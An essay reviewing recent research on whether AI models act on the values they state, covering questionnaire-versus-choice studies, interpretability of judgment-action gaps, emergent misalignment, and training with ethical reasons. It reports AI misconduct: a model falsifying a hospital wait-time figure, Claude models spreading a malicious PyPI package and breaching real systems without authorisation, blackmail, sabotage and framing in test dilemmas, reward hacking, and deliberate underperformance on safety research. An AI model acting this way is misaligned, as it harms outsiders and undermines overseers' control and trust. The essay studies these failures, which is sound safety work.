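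A later comparison found less difference between models and people. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a values questionnaire, then had them choose responses to dilemmas from Reddit. The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The models' choices were almost identical to one another and close to the human average. Perhaps the dilemmas largely determined the answers, since even someone who values excitement highly may tell a stranger in debt to save money.

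### Acting against a judgment

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested something closer to conduct by putting the model inside the situation. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works in the office of a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. The hospital earns a bonus if the average is below 30 minutes, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. A small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When the prompt told the model that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. The model took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening.

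The comparison is slightly unfair because the model could reason before it judged but had to act by replying with a single letter. But the same was true in matching scenarios without the pressure, where the model contradicted itself less often, so the lack of reasoning can't explain the whole gap.

The later stages of training seem to determine whether a model has this gap. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained a model from the same Llama-3.1 weights. Meta's model acted against its own judgments under pressure, while Ai2's showed no detectable gap. Both had learned from the same original text, so that text can't explain the difference.

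When OLMo-3 and Meta's model reasoned about the stakes before acting, their conduct came closer to their judgments. But the reasoning seems to have worked by making OLMo-3 follow written rules, because it had this effect even where following the rule would harm somebody who wasn't present. Reasoning also doesn't always make models more consistent. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models which values they would encourage in a dilemma, then had them write advice about it. For three of the four, the advice matched the stated values slightly less well when the model reasoned first. This may not be a fault, since good advice often sacrifices one value for another.

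Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause of such gaps inside three open models. Each model judged whether a policy forbade an action and, separately, chose its next action from a list that included the forbidden one. Sometimes it judged correctly but still preferred the forbidden action. Its internal state still contained information about safety when it chose, so it hadn't simply lost the rule. The researchers then altered that state in a way that reliably pushed the judgment towards "block". At the standard strength, this change had less than 4 per cent as much effect on the choice as a change aimed directly at the action.

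In one of the models, though, the choice shifted strongly when the written verdict itself changed. A judgment may therefore guide a model's action mainly after the model has written it down and can read it back. This would help explain why reasoning before acting made a difference in Dana's office.

Tests with longer tasks also find gaps between the values models state and what they do. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent-ValueBench* that a model can rank values differently when it answers multiple-choice questions than when it carries out tasks that involve the same conflicts. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that models pursuing performance targets broke ethical constraints and afterwards correctly identified their own actions as unethical.

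But models' stated preferences do predict some of their behavior. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models tried to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error. They tended to try more often when they had said they liked the idea of donating to that recipient. The correlation ranged from 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse on some safety research, a drop it associated with the model's ethical doubts.

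### Mistaken or reckless?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model was asked to find a secret on a fictional company's machine and told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access.

Claude Mythos 5 tried to get the secret by publishing a malicious software package that it expected the fictional company to install. It uploaded the package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security firm's database. Throughout, the model generally described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

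If the model sincerely believed this, its values might not be at fault. But that excuse is weaker if it had evidence to the contrary in front of it and carried on anyway, as Anthropic's tests suggest Mythos 5 did. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

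Anthropic then edited the record of the incident and had the model continue from there. In one edit, it added signs that the system was real just before the model committed to the upload. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by that route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22 per cent of continuations.

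Stronger evidence didn't make the model more cautious, as it should have if a false belief had been the only problem. The plain statement did stop it, which suggests it wasn't wholly indifferent to outsiders, unless it took the statement as a hint about what the testers wanted. The results fit a model that avoids harm when it is certain of it but accepts a serious risk of harm to finish a task. That is a failure of values as well as of belief, and the drive to finish may have helped produce the false belief.

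Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it was attacking a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the rate at which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had. The model could apply the norm against unauthorised access but hadn't checked whether its own access was authorised.

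The other two models showed more restraint at times. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns from that point. After its task had become impossible, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon it, both before and during its attacks, but a fault prevented it from doing so.

These were unusual tests, run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, and Anthropic was judging its own products. It has given the evaluation group METR access for an independent investigation. The faulty set-up doesn't explain everything, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

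### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining a model can reveal how its values are connected. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues trained models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic responses to general questions. The toxic responses didn't occur when the training code was secure, or when the training examples presented the flawed code as educational.

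The flaws alone can't have caused the change, since the educational examples contained flaws too. The change seems to have depended on what the flaws implied about whoever wrote them. If a model stored its values as separate rules, one about code and another about insults, training it to break the first should not have affected the second. The training may have changed which sort of character the model imitates, because someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program probably behaves badly in other ways. Or it may have weakened earlier safety training that had supported many kinds of good conduct at once. On either explanation, the model's conduct in very different situations depends on something shared.

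Anthropic saw a similar effect after training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, earning a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly. In a simulated security test, this version attacked an outside company in 38 per cent of runs. None of the eight released models that Anthropic tested did so.

### Examples of good behaviour and reasons for it

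If narrow training can worsen a model's behaviour broadly, the right training might also improve it broadly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional dilemmas, this model blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime at an average rate of 22 per cent across the three.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when they used examples in which the AI also resisted but more often discussed its ethical reasons. In another set of examples, the AI faced no temptation itself and gave careful advice to users who described their own ethical dilemmas. Training on these examples worked as well as 28 times as much training on direct temptations,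 and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of conduct.

Training a model on what to say to others therefore changed what it did. This is some of the best evidence that a model's stated values and its conduct can be connected, though Chen and colleagues found that the connection may be weak. Reasons may help because they explain why the forbidden act is wrong, whereas a model trained only on refusals of blackmail could learn to avoid blackmail and little else.

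The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the reasons. The researchers produced the better examples by giving a model extra instructions, such as to be honest and to leave important decisions to people, so the examples may have differed in other ways. For the advice, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent. Rewriting could have improved the verdicts as well as the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also say that other developers might get different results.

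Still, the findings support the thinking behind the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution. In it, Anthropic mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI made a related argument when it reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. It reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why its principles matter.

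Teaching a model reasons isn't enough by itself. Anthropic had used such methods since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 was presumably trained with them. But Anthropic left some exercises that rewarded accepting that a task was impossible out of the model's final training. It now thinks this was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's bad conduct. A model may need practice in giving up on impossible tasks as well as an explanation of when to do so.

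### Does being moved by values require feeling?

People with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care much about it, which suggests that norms influence people through their feelings. The two adults whose prefrontal cortex was injured in infancy, and whom punishment didn't deter, suggest the same. On this view, Mythos 5 behaved as we should expect of a system without feelings, and could acknowledge that it might be harming real people and carry on because the thought didn't trouble it.

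The opposing view is that feelings matter only for their effects. Distress at another person's pain interrupts what we are doing and makes us give that pain more weight than whatever we stood to gain. On this view, anything else with these effects would guide conduct just as well. Claude Sonnet 4 became much less willing to blackmail people after training that wasn't designed to give it feelings. People also often act against their values, even though they have feelings.

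We can study a model's preferences without settling whether it feels anything. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. All 20 strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. This shows that a disposition can govern a model's choices, but not that the model cares about anyone, since a person who avoids awkward truths may only want an easy conversation.

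If learning human values doesn't require feeling, something else must be able to keep a value influential over a long task. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to leave outside systems alone, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. People's concern for others often lasts much longer without any reminder. Training might give a model an equally lasting aversion to harm, but we couldn't tell from its conduct whether it felt anything.
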